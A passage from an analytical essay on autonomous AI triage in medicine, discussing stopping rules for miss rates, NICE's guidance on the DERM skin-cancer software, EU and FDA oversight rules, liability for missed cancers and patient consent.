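| 45 | 55% | 16.0 | 96% | 99% |

A limit of ten would rarely interrupt a programme that is working as expected, but it would fail to detect a doubling of missed cases more than a third of the time. A limit of eight would detect a doubling five times in six, but would cause a false alarm about once every six years. The programme could use both limits, with eight cases leading to a second round of testing and ten to immediate action.

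The rule must also include the next step. For skin lesions, the hospital can bring back the second read the same day. If the mobile unit switched off the software, it would test only people with a long cough and find 40 cases. The cough rule and the software together would find 73, even at a sensitivity of 55%. The unit should therefore lower the threshold as far as the laboratory's capacity allows, and turn the software off only if that fails and a better option is available.

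Existing guidance does not set the miss rate at which a hospital should stop relying on the software. The American College of Radiology advises practices to decide who may take AI offline and to record in advance the criteria for returning to an older version or withdrawing the software. Its specific examples of stopping rules, such as a marked fall in accuracy or staff persistently overriding the results, concern children. Automated triage produces no overrides to count unless the programme lets staff override it. Under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), the company must report new safety concerns, and NICE may withdraw its guidance if data collection is late or unlikely to answer the open questions. These powers are useful, but a hospital still has to choose its own maximum miss rate. Preferably, someone other than the manager whose waiting-time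 target depends on the software should enforce it.

### What health authorities accept

NICE's committee at first proposed more research on DERM before the NHS used it. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allows three years of use while the company collects evidence. NICE will then decide on routine adoption. Hospitals must monitor the software's performance during this period. They may use it with or without a second read, except for people with black or brown skin.

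The second read is not very expensive. The company charges £17 to review a case, and NICE's external assessors estimated that the review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 60 of 1,000 eligible patients have cancer, and specificity is 42% as in the company's model, the software would mark about 398 patients for discharge. Reviewing them all would cost about £6,800 and find roughly two more cancers, or about £3,800 per extra cancer found. The real cost per cancer is higher because reviewers also send back many harmless lesions, which then need an appointment.

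NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026, leaving the recommendations unchanged but revising the list of missing evidence. It had considered a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists essential for the final decision, but now counts it as supporting evidence. NICE describes the existing indirect evidence on this point as good, but the change is still hard to welcome because the comparison determines whether patients are better off. More helpfully, NICE now asks for separate data on autonomous use and on use with a second read. Otherwise, good results from reviewed cases could be taken as evidence about unreviewed ones.

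NHS England supports the guidance and suggests that each site start with a second read and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how the process works locally. According to the evidence plan, the company may want to track how often clinicians disagree with the software, as a sign of automation bias. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that reviewers have become complacent or that the software has improved. Once a site stops reviewing discharges, it can no longer measure disagreement about them.

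In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics tells hospitals that NICE's safeguards are guidance they can consider locally. It also says that its regulatory approval covers discharge for all skin types, although its platform can send patients with black or brown skin for review. Both statements may be correct, but a hospital that dropped this review because it was legally allowed to would have very little evidence to support the decision.

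DERM's European certificate goes further than NICE does. Skin Analytics announced in *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that the software had obtained a Class III CE mark, the most strictly scrutinised category under EU device law, for detecting cancer without a clinician's review. The mark lets the company sell DERM for that purpose across the EU, but it cannot show that a particular clinic takes good photographs or has patients like those in the studies.

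The EU's AI Act will add duties for medical AI. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. It does not require someone to check every result, so a gate could probably comply if staff can do all three. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Medical devices should fall under the later date, which is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

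The FDA cleared IDx-DR to decide on its own which people with diabetes should see an eye specialist, but its rule for radiology triage software keeps every image in the radiologist's queue. The difference is reasonable given the tasks. IDx-DR looks for one disease in people who are due for another screening in a year. A chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, and a patient whose image goes unread may not have another appointment.

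In 2026 the FDA also declined to relax its checks on software that radiologists use. The company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage programs from premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows before sale that a device is equivalent to an existing one. The exemption would have covered manufacturers with an earlier clearance, and they would have had to monitor their products after sale. Harrison.ai argued that the US process is burdensome and badly suited to fast-changing AI, according to *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* in Radiology Business.

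On 1 April, the FDA refused a petition to exempt radiology AI products from 510(k) clearance. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had looked at several years of cleared applications for one type of device. It had put every one on hold before clearing it, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier clearance. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a change in the software from the images, because the true diagnosis often emerges only after a mistake has affected the patient. Every product in the petition was meant for use by someone able to read the image unaided. If that person can miss the software's errors, they can also go unnoticed in a clinic where nobody opens the image.

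US radiology societies' positions have changed less than the technology has. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that, in a 2020 letter, the two main societies included software that identifies normal scans among the kinds they considered unsafe. They wanted the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI until AI had a proven record under supervision. But they welcomed autonomous software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons. Such software can add a finding without replacing a radiologist's reading.

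By 2024 the societies had joined a statement suggesting how to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The even stricter 2026 practice parameter recommends that only people who can judge whether the output is correct should use imaging AI, and it defines the proper user as a physician who could do the same work without it. Read literally, that rules out the software-only tuberculosis triage that WHO accepts. The societies' advice warrants some caution because they represent the people whose work the software would replace, but they are also writing for American hospitals, where a radiologist is normally available.

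### Who is responsible for a missed case?

One objection to automated gates is that a patient whose cancer is missed has no doctor to hold responsible. The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Fully autonomous AI clinical decision making* (2025) replies that it would be unfair to blame clinicians who had no part in the decision, and expects patients' disputes to be with health providers and AI developers. Skin Analytics' *BMA*, a response to the British Medical Association's principles for AI, says the company is legally responsible for DERM's decisions when hospitals use the software as intended. It adds that autonomous use makes liability clearer because nobody can attribute the software's error to a reviewing clinician.

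The company has a commercial interest in removing the reviewer, but its argument has merit, because a dermatologist who glances at hundreds of proposed discharges could easily take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching. The weakness is the phrase "as intended". If a healthcare assistant photographed the wrong mole, or used DERM on a lesion it excludes, the company could blame the hospital. The patient would then have to find out which of them was at fault, using records held by the company and the hospital. A contract can solve much of this by having the hospital compensate the patient first and recover the money from the company later. Such an arrangement may not protect American radiologists, because the practice parameter places final responsibility on the practice and the physician who uses the software.

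Bevan Brittan also raises the opposite risk, that a court might find a hospital negligent for not using AI. The court would probably consider how many other hospitals use the software, what professional bodies advise, the likely harm from using it or not using it, and the cost. The firm's example relies on the doubtful comparison between DERM's 99.8% and dermatologists' 98.9%. The argument for negligence will be stronger where the alternative is a long wait or no reader at all.

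### What patients should agree to

NHS England recommends that hospitals get patients' informed consent before the software analyses their images, and NICE also considers consent necessary. In interviews with 21 patients at four sites, patients were very satisfied, mainly because they were seen quickly. For some, a professional's review was an important reason for accepting AI. Lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination and worried about software acting alone.

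A form should state not only that the hospital uses AI but also that a doctor might never look at the picture, which most patients would want to know. It should also give the risk in plain numbers. By the company's own figures, about 1 in 200 people whom DERM sends home has some form of skin cancer, and about 1 in 1,000 has melanoma. The patient needs the same information about the alternative, including how long she would wait for it.

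Consent means little if refusing leaves a patient much worse off. At the two hospital sites where DERM discharged patients on its own, 14% of patients did not agree to a decision by software. If refusing had meant waiting months longer, many more would have agreed just to be seen. The mobile tuberculosis unit has no radiologist for people who decline the software, but staff could offer them the sputum test directly. If 1% of the cohort declined, this would take at most 100 tests, and the laboratory has only 33 left over from its capacity of 2,000. The programme would have to buy more tests or raise its threshold slightly, a small change that is worth making to give people a real choice.

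A patient can decide whether she would rather have a quick answer from software or a later one from a doctor. Her consent should not replace local testing and audits, though, because that could shift the risk to someone who cannot judge it. No patient can tell whether a threshold of 50 suits her district, or whether last month's update changed the scores.
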